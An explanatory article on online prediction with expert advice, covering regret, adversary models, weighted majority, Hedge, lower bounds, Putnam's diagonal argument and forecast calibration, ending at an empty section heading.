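# Online Prediction on Adversarial and Stochastic Data Streams: When Assuming Structure Is Justified

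## What is online prediction, and what can be assumed about a data stream?

Online prediction is the problem of forecasting the items of a stream one at a time, seeing each item only after forecasting it. A weather service does this when it says every morning whether it will rain, and so does an email filter that sorts each message as it arrives. Researchers also call it sequential prediction or online learning. In most of statistics and machine learning, an analyst fits a model to one set of data and then tests it on another. In online prediction, there is only one pass through the data, and the first forecast counts as much as the last. Orabona (2019) points out in *Online Learning* that nobody can rerun the stream to find better settings.

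How well a predictor can perform depends heavily on how the stream is generated. Some methods assume a random source whose patterns can be learned from past data. Others make no assumptions about the data and must perform well even if an opponent chooses it to make them fail.

### The protocol

Every round has the same four steps:

1. Side information and expert advice arrive. Side information is anything known beforehand that may bear on the outcome, such as this morning's air pressure. An expert is any source of predictions that the predictor may consult: a person, a statistical model, or a fixed rule like "always say yes".
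2. The predictor commits to a forecast.
3. The outcome becomes known.
4. The predictor and all the experts take their losses.

A loss is the penalty for one prediction, here a number between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no guess has a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Forecasts can also be probabilities. In an example from *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997), a forecast of a 70% chance of rain has a loss of 0.7 if the day stays dry and 0.3 if it rains. Each loss equals the chance of being wrong for someone who says "rain" with probability 0.7 and "dry" otherwise, so the two ways of scoring agree on average.

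The running example has 16 experts and 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes. The predictor does not need to understand how any expert works, because it can rely on their records alone. Each outcome shows how well all 16 experts predicted, so the predictor can also score the experts whose advice it did not follow.

### Regret

Total loss is a poor measure of skill when nobody knows how hard the stream is. If the outcomes can be anything, then in the worst case no method does better than random guessing, and a ranking of methods by worst-case loss comes to nothing. The usual way out is to compare the predictor with a comparison class, meaning a chosen set of experts or rules. Regret is the predictor's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of that class, chosen in hindsight:

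$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{i=1,\dots,N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f_{i,t},y_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the predictor's forecast in round $t$, $f_{i,t}$ is the forecast of expert $i$, $y_t$ is the outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. In the running example $T$ is 10,000 and $N$ is 16.

Orabona reaches this formula from the random case, which makes it look less arbitrary. Suppose the task is to guess numbers between 0 and 1 that are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the penalty is the squared error. Anyone who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time, and their average penalty per round would be the variance. The fair score for everyone else is how much their penalty exceeds the variance, which is the same as the excess over the best single guess. Without a distribution, the variance is no longer defined, but any list of numbers still has a best single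 guess in hindsight, and the excess over that guess's penalty is the regret.

In an example game with five rounds and three experts, the predictor copies whichever expert has made the fewest mistakes so far, with ties going to the expert listed first. Researchers call this rule follow the leader.

| Round | Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no (1) | yes (0) | no (1) | no (1) |
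| 2 | no | no (0) | yes (1) | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| 3 | no | yes (1) | yes (1) | no (0) | yes (1) |
| 4 | yes | yes (0) | no (1) | no (1) | yes (0) |
| 5 | no | yes (1) | yes (1) | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| Total loss | | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best expert, A, has a loss of 3 and the predictor has a loss of 4, so the regret is 1. The regret is low only because the experts were bad. The predictor was wrong four times out of five, and a coin would have done better on average, with an expected loss of 2.5 and an expected regret of −0.5 (regret can be negative). If we add a fourth expert who always says "no" and makes two mistakes, the same five guesses have a regret of 2.

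At full scale, too, regret can be low when the forecasts are worthless. If the best of the 16 experts makes 4,900 mistakes over 10,000 rounds and the predictor makes 5,000, the regret is 100, or one hundredth of a mistake per round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that this is common because most possible sequences look random to both the predictor and the experts, so they all do about equally badly. The hard sequences are those with a structure that one expert predicts well, because the predictor has to identify that expert quickly and follow its forecasts.

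Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero. They call a predictor with this property "no-regret". *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves a bound that, in the running example, keeps the expected regret of a randomised rule called Hedge below about 118 on every possible stream. Regret counts only the mistakes beyond those of the best expert, so Hedge can still predict badly if every expert does.

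### From random streams to opponents who watch

A stronger assumption about the data rules out more streams and so allows better guarantees on those that remain.

The strongest assumption in common use is that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that every item comes from the same probability distribution, regardless of what came before. Spins of a roulette wheel are an example. An opponent could at most choose the wheel before play starts, and could not use anything they saw during play to influence later spins.

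A somewhat weaker assumption is that the stream is stationary or changes slowly. In a stationary stream, an item may depend on earlier items, but the pattern of dependence does not change. Rain in a place without marked seasons is roughly stationary, since wet days follow wet days at about the same rate this year as last. Household demand for electricity changes slowly, as people replace their heating and their cars. Under both assumptions there is still no opponent, and items may depend on the stream's past but never on the forecasts.

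The next kind of stream is an arbitrary fixed sequence, with no probabilities behind it. Theorists describe it as the work of an oblivious adversary, an opponent who may know the predictor's algorithm in full but must fix all 10,000 outcomes before the first prediction, and so cannot react to the predictions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give weather forecasting and the coding of a speech signal as examples, because in both the forecasts have no effect on what comes next. A forecaster can also treat weather as stationary, but only by relying on a regularity that someone who treats it as an arbitrary sequence does not assume.

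An adaptive adversary picks each item during the game, so it can react to the predictor's earlier choices. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a regular partner can do this, as can a spammer who watches which messages get through. Suppose the running example has reached round 501 and the predictor chooses at random which expert to follow. The adversary knows the algorithm and has seen the first 500 choices, so it can often work out that the predictor will follow expert 3 with probability 0.4 and expert 7 with probability 0.2. It cannot see the draw itself. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, use the same order of moves, in which the player settles on a distribution, the adversary picks the item, and only then does the player draw.

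Definitions differ slightly in what the adversary can see. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) assumes a stronger adversary, who can also read the algorithm's internal memory but not the current random draw. In the 1997 game of Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, the adversary chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast, but the forecast is a probability, so the adversary learns the odds but not the result of any random draw.

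The distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only if the predictor randomizes. An adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can simulate it in advance and fix the outcomes that defeat it, so it gains nothing by observing the predictions as they are made. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this equivalence to treat the adversary as oblivious or adaptive, whichever is more convenient.

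Randomised predictors can perform differently against oblivious and adaptive adversaries, though often they do not. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if a predictor's probabilities depend only on past outcomes, and not on its own past draws, then any bound on its expected regret against an oblivious adversary also holds against an adaptive one, because past draws reveal nothing about what such a predictor will do next. However, ordinary regret is measured against the best expert on the stream that actually occurred, and an adaptive adversary might have produced a different stream if the predictor had followed that expert all along.

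Each assumption in this order is a special case of the one after it. An i.i.d. stream is stationary, and *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that may generate its sequence at random. A regret bound that holds for every fixed sequence therefore also holds for random ones. Rakhlin and colleagues describe both i.i.d. and fully adversarial data with one model, in which an adversary picks a probability distribution from a permitted set in each round. The data are i.i.d. if the set contains only one distribution, the same in every round, and the adversary is unrestricted if the set contains every distribution. They consider neither extreme a reasonable model of the real world, and *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) also places most real environments somewhere between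 the two.

### Patternless, changing and hostile streams

Orabona, like most theorists, uses "adversary" to mean whatever mechanism generates the numbers. A bound against an adversary covers the worst case, whether or not anyone means harm. Three different situations can make a predictor do badly.

The first is data with no pattern. If the 10,000 outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, every predictor makes 5,000 mistakes on average, and no method can do better. There is still some regret even though nobody is exploiting the predictor, because the luckiest of 16 experts who guess independently will make about 90 fewer mistakes than the average by chance.

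Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. When a new factory alters a town's demand for electricity, forecasts based on last year's figures are suddenly wrong, sometimes badly, but the errors need not occur where the forecasting method is weakest.

The word "adversarial" properly applies to the third case, in which someone who gains from the predictor's errors alters the data. For example, a spammer rewrites a message because the filter caught the last version. The errors then fall where the filter is weakest, because the spammer looks for those weaknesses, and correcting the filter leads the spammer to change the messages again.

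To tell whether a stream responds to the predictor, one can ask whether the data would change under a different predictor. The coin would land the same way and the factory would still open, but the spam would change. A response does not establish hostility, because drivers who avoid a road after a forecast of heavy traffic are also responding, with no ill will. The test also misses data that someone who has studied the algorithm prepares in advance to make it fail. Such data are hostile but technically oblivious, because they do not depend on the predictions actually made.

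Whether the opponent is oblivious can depend on who is predicting. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call the stock market an obvious case of an opponent that is not oblivious. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, use the market as their example of an oblivious opponent, for an investor whose trades are too small to move prices. Both are right, so choosing an assumption is partly a judgement about how much one's own actions affect the data. Recht (2026), in *You Play to Win the Game*, goes further and argues that how powerful to make the opponent is a subjective decision, because nobody knows the future, though a modeller can at least state that decision precisely.

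### Two traditions

Statistics and time-series forecasting are at the random end of this range. Analysts assume that the outcomes come from a stationary process, estimate its properties from past data, and consider a prediction rule good if its expected loss under that process is low.

The other tradition grew out of game theory and decision theory in the 1950s. According to Orabona, the idea of regret seems to go back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. In 1957 James Hannan extended it to repeated games, giving a randomised strategy whose average regret tends to zero against any opponent. David Blackwell's work in the same decade, on games with several payoffs at once, leads to strategies with the same property. Hannan had been an army weather forecaster in the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalls searching old records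 for days like the present one and predicting whatever had usually followed.

Few people took up the specifics of Hannan's 1957 paper, perhaps because of its cryptic style, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suggest. Computer scientists returned to the problem around 1990, when Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Volodya Vovk introduced prediction with expert advice. It became widely known only later in the 1990s that Hannan's work had come first.

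The statistical and adversarial traditions make different assumptions, but their guarantees and methods can overlap. A low-regret algorithm that runs on i.i.d. data also yields the usual statistical guarantees. In the number-guessing game with squared error, both a statistician and an online learner may guess the average of the numbers so far. The statistician does so because the future should resemble the past. Orabona justifies the same guess against an adversary without that assumption, using the fact that the best single guess in hindsight is itself an average and one more number barely changes it.

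## What can be guaranteed against an opponent who knows the predictor?

A deterministic predictor that must answer yes or no can guarantee nothing useful against such an opponent. The opponent runs a copy of the predictor to find its next answer and makes the outcome the opposite, so the predictor is wrong in all 10,000 rounds. Suppose we compare it with two experts, "always yes" and "always no". Exactly one of them is right in each round, so the better one makes at most 5,000 mistakes and the predictor's regret is at least 5,000. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is at least $T/2$. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, attributes this result to the information theorist Thomas Cover.

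If the opponent can run the predictor too, a more sophisticated algorithm, such as a large neural network, still loses every round, just as a one-line rule would. Adding experts does not help either, because the predictor is still wrong every time and a longer list can only lower the best expert's loss.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same construction against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to give a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg sets out two conditions that Putnam thought such a formula should meet. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, so that after enough items, the probability it gives to the correct next one stays above one half. It should also be computable, since otherwise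 nobody could use it as a method.

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, an opponent can build a stream one item at a time. The opponent computes the probability that the predictor gives to "yes" for the next item, then makes the item "no" if that probability is above one half and "yes" otherwise. The stream is a computable pattern because a short program can generate it by running the predictor and applying this rule. But the predictor never gives the correct next item more than a 50% chance.

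The argument also applies to predictors that state probabilities. On such a stream, a probability forecast loses at least 0.5 per round, while a yes-or-no answer loses 1.

Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider some of the patterns Putnam wanted a formula to learn, such as one in which the prime-numbered positions are special. He would have admitted only laws in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. This restriction escapes Putnam's argument, because a computable predictor can learn every pattern on a list that some program can write out. Putnam thought that scientists escape it differently, by proposing hypotheses over time and using the first one that still fits the data. Sterkenburg objects that this method learns only the patterns that somebody happens to propose, and that Carnap's approach would do as well if it were also allowed to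 use hypotheses as they are proposed.

The other option is to give up computability. One of the methods Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 takes a weighted average of all computable predictors. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this average learns every computable pattern but is not itself computable, so no machine can run it.

Cover's opponent succeeds because the predictor is not allowed to hedge its answers, and Putnam's stream succeeds because the predictor has to learn every computable pattern. A predictor can do far better if it may hedge and only has to keep up with 16 given experts. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) quotes Cover and Shenhar, who in 1977 described the aim as procedures that "exploit any apparent order in the sequence", without assuming that a distribution generated it.

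### How follow the leader fails

Follow the leader, an obvious way to keep up with a list of experts, can fail even without an opponent. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two experts. Expert A starts with a loss of one half, as a forecaster who gave a 50% chance would, and from then on the two experts take turns being wrong.

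| Round | Totals before the round (A, B) | Leader | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of follow the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | tie | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| 2 | ½, 0 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | ½, 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1½, 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1½, 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, follow the leader divides its weight equally between the tied experts. After that, the leading expert is wrong in every round. Over 10,000 rounds A loses 4,999.5, B loses 5,000 and follow the leader loses 9,999.25, for a regret of 4,999.75. The rule moves all its weight to an expert that leads by half a point, although here that lead is no evidence that the expert is better. Any data with a two-day cycle could cause the same failure by accident, although follow the leader does very well on many random streams.

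### Weighted majority

The remedy is to reduce an expert's influence gradually as it makes mistakes. The simplest version, the halving algorithm, assumes that one of the experts is perfect. It predicts by majority vote and permanently drops every expert that errs. Each time the vote is wrong, it drops at least half of the remaining experts, so with 16 experts it makes at most four mistakes. If no expert is perfect, the algorithm fails because it eventually drops them all.

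Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, penalized experts for mistakes instead of removing them. They had in mind someone who has several prediction algorithms, or one algorithm with several possible settings, and expects one of them to work but does not know which. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The predictor gives the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight, then multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by a fixed factor, such as one half.

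With a factor of one half, a predictor that follows the best of $N$ experts, who makes $m$ mistakes, makes at most

$$M\le 2.41\,(m+\log_2 N)$$

mistakes itself, on any stream whatever. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves this by tracking the total weight $W$ of all the experts:

1. At the start, $W=N$.
2. When the predictor is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. That half is now halved, so $W$ falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After $M$ mistakes, $W\le N(3/4)^M$.
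3. The best expert has been halved $m$ times and still has weight $(1/2)^m$, so $W$ is at least that.
4. Together, $(1/2)^m\le N(3/4)^M$. Taking logarithms gives $M\le (m+\log_2 N)/\log_2(4/3)$, and $1/\log_2(4/3)$ is about 2.41.

The predictor cannot make many mistakes unless the best expert does too. If the best of 16 experts makes 20 mistakes, the predictor makes at most 2.41 × 24, or about 58, however long the stream is.

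The bound may be useless on short streams. *Online Learning with Experts* (Sauerwald, 2022) gives a ten-round example with three experts, in which the predictor makes five mistakes and the best expert makes three. The bound is eleven mistakes, one more than the number of rounds.

The guarantee improves if several experts are good. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if $k$ of the experts make at most $m$ mistakes each, the $\log N$ in the bound becomes $\log(N/k)$, because the good experts together start with a larger share of the total weight. They also describe a variant that keeps every weight above a floor, so that an expert that did badly early on can recover quickly if the stream changes and it starts predicting well.

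### Choosing at random

No deterministic rule can reduce the factor of 2.41 below 2, because Cover's opponent can force $T$ mistakes while the better of two experts makes at most $T/2$. The randomised form of weighted majority avoids this limit by picking one expert with probability proportional to its weight and giving that expert's answer.

Randomising helps most when the vote is close. Suppose 51% of the weight is behind "yes" and the outcome is "no". The deterministic rule is certainly wrong, but the randomised rule is wrong with probability 0.51. An opponent can make the randomised rule certain to be wrong only by choosing an outcome for which every expert that still has any weight is wrong, so those experts also incur a loss.

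Charikar's proof again follows the total weight. Let $F_t$ be the share of the weight that is wrong in round $t$. This is also the probability that the predictor errs, so its expected number of mistakes is the sum of the $F_t$. Halving the wrong experts multiplies $W$ by $1-F_t/2$, which is at most $e^{-F_t/2}$. The total weight therefore ends at no more than $N$ times $e^{-\mathbb{E}[M]/2}$, and it still has to be at least $(1/2)^m$. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

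$$\mathbb{E}[M]\le 2m\ln 2+2\ln N\approx 1.39\,m+2\ln N.$$

With 16 experts and 20 mistakes by the best, that is about 33 expected mistakes, against 58 for the deterministic rule.

A gentler penalty lowers the factor on $m$ and raises the factor on $\ln N$. If wrong experts keep three quarters of their weight, the bound becomes about $1.15m+4\ln N$. In the same example this gives 34, which is no improvement, but the gentler penalty is clearly better when $m$ is larger. When the best of 16 experts makes 4,900 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the deterministic bound is about 11,800 mistakes, which is more than the number of rounds. The randomised bound is about 6,800 with halving and 5,650 with the gentler penalty. Tossing a coin would give 5,000 on average, so the penalty has to be very gentle for the bound to be useful when all the experts are mediocre.

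### Hedge

Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997, is randomised weighted majority with an adjustable penalty, and it allows any losses between 0 and 1. Let $L_{i,t-1}$ be the total loss of expert $i$ before round $t$. Hedge follows expert $i$ with probability

$$p_{i,t}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_{j,t-1}}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly Hedge reduces the probability of picking experts that do badly. If $\eta$ is zero, Hedge always picks each expert with equal probability, and as $\eta$ grows without limit, Hedge approaches follow the leader.

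To bound its regret, let $W_t$ be the sum of $e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$ over all experts. It starts at $N$. Write $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss of expert $i$ in round $t$ and $h_t=\sum_i p_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}$ for Hedge's expected loss in that round. Then

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\sum_{i}p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}\;\le\;W_{t-1}\,e^{-\eta h_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is a standard result due to Wassily Hoeffding, which holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1. The total weight thus shrinks in step with Hedge's own loss, apart from a small error of $\eta^2/8$ in the exponent. After $T$ rounds the total weight is still at least the weight of the best expert. If $H$ is Hedge's total expected loss and $L^*$ is the best expert's loss, then

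$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le N\,e^{-\eta H+\eta^2T/8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad H-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of learning too slowly and the second is the price of reacting too strongly to noise. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes them equal and gives

$$\text{Regret}_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

In the running example, $\eta$ is about 0.047 and the two terms are about 59 each, so the expected regret is at most 118 in 10,000 rounds, or just over one extra mistake per hundred rounds. Each mistake reduces an expert's weight by less than 5%, so an expert ten mistakes behind the leader is chosen about 62% as often as the leader.

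Hedge keeps its regret low on the alternating stream because it changes its probabilities slowly. With two experts and the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, a lead of half a point raises the probability Hedge gives the leading expert from 0.5 to only 0.503. Hedge still slightly favours the wrong expert every time, but its final regret is about 30, compared with almost 5,000 for follow the leader.

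Even on a Putnam-style stream built against it, Hedge does nearly as well as the best expert. Its expected loss on such a stream is at least 5,000, and its regret is at most 118, so even the best of the 16 experts must lose at least 4,882. The stream can therefore make Hedge predict no better than a coin only if none of the experts predicts much better than a coin.

Setting the learning rate this way requires knowing $T$ in advance. If $T is unknown, the predictor can start with a guess and restart with double the guess whenever the stream outlasts it, which makes the constant in the bound somewhat larger. Knowing the best expert's loss $L^*$ in advance can help more. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that, with this knowledge, an algorithm closely related to Hedge has a regret of at most $\sqrt{L^*\ln N}+\tfrac12\log_2 N$. If the best of 16 experts makes 20 mistakes, this bound is about 9,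 however long the stream is. If that expert makes 4,900 mistakes, the bound is about 119, so knowing $L^*$ doesn't help when even the best expert is poor.

### How much regret is unavoidable

No predictor can do substantially better than Hedge in the worst case, and random losses are enough to prove this. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets every expert's loss in every round to 0 or 1 by an independent fair coin toss. Every predictor then has an expected loss of $T/2$, and its expected regret is the expected amount by which the best expert's total loss falls below $T/2$ by chance.

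The size of that lead follows from chance variation. Over 10,000 tosses, an expert's total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, or $\sqrt{T}/2$. For large $N$, the lowest of $N$ such totals is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean. Multiplying the two gives $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, which is the Hedge bound. If a predictor's regret averages that much over random streams, it must be at least that large on some stream.

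The lower and upper bounds match exactly only in the limit of many rounds and many experts. The luckiest of 16 experts is on average about 1.77 standard deviations ahead, so the coin-toss argument shows that a regret of about 88 is unavoidable in the running example, while Hedge guarantees at most 118. Part of this gap comes from Hedge itself rather than from a loose proof. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that an opponent can force the regret of multiplicative weights, the family that Hedge belongs to, up to $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. Even if the learning rate varies over time or is drawn at random, the opponent can still force at least two thirds of that regret.

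Finding the best possible predictor is much harder. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe an exactly optimal one, but it needs a calculation over all the ways the game could continue, which is rarely practical. Mathematicians have found explicit solutions for games with only a few experts, mostly in a version that ends with a small fixed probability after each round. Cover solved the case of two experts in the 1960s, and Gravin, Peres and Sivan solved the random-ending version for three experts about fifty years later. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, recount this history and add the solution for five. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average, the smallest regret a predictor can guarantee is about 35 with two experts, 47 with three, 56 with four and 61 with five.

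With three or four experts, the opponent's best strategy is to rank them by their records so far and toss a coin to decide whether those in odd places or those in even places do well in the next round. Every expert then has an even chance in each round, so the predictor's choice makes no difference to its expected loss. The opponent gains only by keeping the experts close together, so that one of them will end up well ahead of the predictor by luck. Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that this strategy is best for any number of experts. But Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, prove that with six or more, no fixed rule based on rank alone is optimal everywhere, so the best opponent must also consider how far apart the experts are. The best strategy for 16 experts is unknown, but Calder and Drenska collect and sharpen bounds that put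 the smallest guaranteed regret between about 81 and 104 when the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average.

### The hidden coin

The Hedge bound holds against an adaptive adversary as well as an oblivious one, because the proof makes no assumption about how the losses are generated. It holds even if the opponent chooses every loss to harm the predictor. The opponent must, however, fix the losses of round $t$ before the predictor's random draw in that round. The expected loss in round $t$, given the earlier rounds, is then $h_t$.

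This argument relies on the predictor observing the losses of all 16 experts, so that Hedge's probabilities depend only on the experts' records and not on its own past draws. If the predictor observed only the loss of the expert it had followed, it would have to estimate the other experts' losses from its own draws. Those draws would then affect its later probabilities, and the argument would not apply without changes.

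Even with an expected regret of 118, the actual regret can be higher by chance. A standard inequality for sums of bounded random steps, which also covers adaptive adversaries, shows that the actual loss has less than a 1% chance of exceeding the expected loss by more than 152. So with 99% probability, the regret over 10,000 rounds is below about 270.

These guarantees fail if the opponent sees the current random draw. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to choose between "always yes" and "always no", and the opponent sees the result before choosing the outcome. The predictor is then wrong every time, and its regret is at least $T/2$, as it would be without randomising.

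Random draws protect the predictor only if the opponent must act before seeing them and cannot predict them. A goalkeeper gains nothing by choosing sides at random if the striker can wait to see the dive. Similarly, if a program uses a random number generator with a known starting value, anyone who knows that value can predict its draws. The harm from a leak is limited by the number of rounds it reveals. If the opponent sees the draw in only 100 of the 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected regret can rise by at most 100, because the loss in each round is at most 1 and Hedge's later probabilities do not depend on its draws.

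### Averaging instead of randomising

When a forecast can be any number between 0 and 1, the predictor may not need to choose an expert at random. Instead of following one expert with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, it can predict the weighted average of their forecasts. This works for every convex loss, meaning one for which the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses. The absolute and squared differences between forecast and outcome are both convex losses. With such a loss, the averaged forecast loses no more than $h_t$, so the regret bound of 118 holds with certainty.

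An averaged forecast involves no random draw that must be hidden, so the opponent may even see the forecast before choosing the outcome, as in the game that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study. If the forecast is 0.5, the opponent in the opening example can cause a loss of only 0.5. Averaging does not make the stated probabilities trustworthy, which is the separate problem of calibration.

The guarantee is far stronger for some convex losses. One is logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the predictor starts with equal weights on 16 experts and updates them by Bayes' rule, which for this loss is the same as Hedge with a learning rate of 1. It then gives the whole stream at least one sixteenth of the probability that the best expert gave it, so, as Sterkenburg shows, its regret never exceeds $\ln 16$, about 2.8, however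 long the stream is. This number is not comparable with 118 mistakes, because logarithmic loss has no upper limit, and a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens incurs an infinite loss.

A predictor can average only when the average is itself an allowed prediction. A forecaster can announce a 60% chance of rain, but a spam filter has to deliver a message or block it. When the choice is binary like this, the predictor must either randomise with a coin the opponent cannot see or face Cover's $T/2$ lower bound on regret. Not everyone thinks it sensible to take such an opponent seriously enough to randomise.

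## Can probability forecasts stay calibrated when outcomes are chosen to spoil them?

Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast value. A predictor can have low regret without being calibrated. If all 16 experts forecast a 70% chance of rain every day and it rains on half the days, a predictor that averages their forecasts has zero regret, but anyone who believes its forecasts will expect rain too often.

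A forecaster can guarantee calibration on every possible stream, but only by randomising or by accepting a slightly weaker definition of calibration. The forecaster can do this without knowing anything about what is being forecast, so calibration is poor evidence of such knowledge.

### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, we group the rounds by forecast and compare the number of times the event happened in each group with the number the forecasts implied. Here is a record of 24 days:

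| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Rainy days implied | Rainy days observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The calibration error is the sum of the last column. In symbols, if the forecaster says $p$ in $n_T(p)$ rounds and the event happens in $m_T(p)$ of them, it is

$$\sum_{p}\left|\,m_T(p)-p\,n_T(p)\,\right|.$$

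The forecasts implied 11 rainy days in total, and there were 10. The calibration error is larger than this difference of one because extra rain on the 20% days does not offset missing rain on the 70% days.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, add a forecaster who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. This forecaster is miscalibrated, with an error of 0.1 per day, but has a Brier score of 0.01 and is far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

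### Expecting to be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability distribution over all possible streams and derives each forecast from it, given what has happened so far. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that such a forecaster must expect to be calibrated. In daily rain forecasting, for example, a rule might select all days with a forecast near 70%. If this or any other rule selects infinitely many days without using the outcome of the day in question, the forecaster is certain that the average forecast on those days and the proportion of them with rain will converge.

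The theorem guarantees calibration only under the forecaster's own probability distribution, which actual outcomes may not follow. Dawid thought this was a problem for Bayesian theory. Suppose it has rained on only 40% of the days that a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. Lowering the next 70% forecast seems sensible, but it would contradict the forecaster's original distribution, because that 70% already takes the whole record into account. A consistent Bayesian must therefore dismiss the evidence of miscalibration as bad luck, however much of it there is.

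Dawid also showed how a wrong model can pass a simple calibration check. Suppose the forecaster treats rain as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely at first. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, the forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. If the proportion of wet days converges, the forecasts converge to the same value and end up calibrated, even if wet days tend to follow wet days. The mistake appears when the check is restricted to days after rain, when the forecasts are too low.

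Dawid doubted that any starting distribution could be calibrated on every stream, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For example, an opponent could set the chance of rain after working out the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the opponent adds 50 points, so a forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain. If the forecast is above 50%, the opponent subtracts it from 100%, so a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance. No forecast equals the resulting chance of rain.

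Dawid's reply of the same year used a simpler stream, described in *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005), in which it rains exactly when the stated chance of rain is below one half. Every day adds at least 0.5 to the calibration error, and these errors never cancel because days with the same forecast all have the same weather. Over 10,000 days the total error is at least 5,000 for any deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not. This is essentially the stream from Putnam's diagonal argument. Real weather does not respond to forecasts, though a bank run might. But here too, the opponent can prepare the stream in advance instead of reacting to each forecast.

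### Randomising the forecast

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated on every stream, even against an adaptive adversary.

Their later survey gives a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the opponent:

1. The forecaster may use only the values $0, 1/k, 2/k,\dots,1$, so that both sides have finitely many strategies.
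2. Suppose the opponent had to reveal a strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Apart from rounding and luck, these forecasts would be calibrated.
3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference to the best achievable result in such a game which side reveals its randomised strategy first. So some randomised strategy does equally well against every opponent, without knowing what the opponent will do.

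The proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. With 11 permitted forecasts and only five rounds, the forecaster has $11^{31}$ deterministic strategies to mix, or about $10^{32}$. Later methods are much simpler and need only a little randomness. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of rain. Dawid's opponent wants rain after the first forecast and sun after the second, but must choose the weather before the toss. If it rains about half the time, both forecasts are nearly right. If it rains more often, the forecaster sees the surplus and moves to a higher pair of forecasts.

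### How small can the error be?

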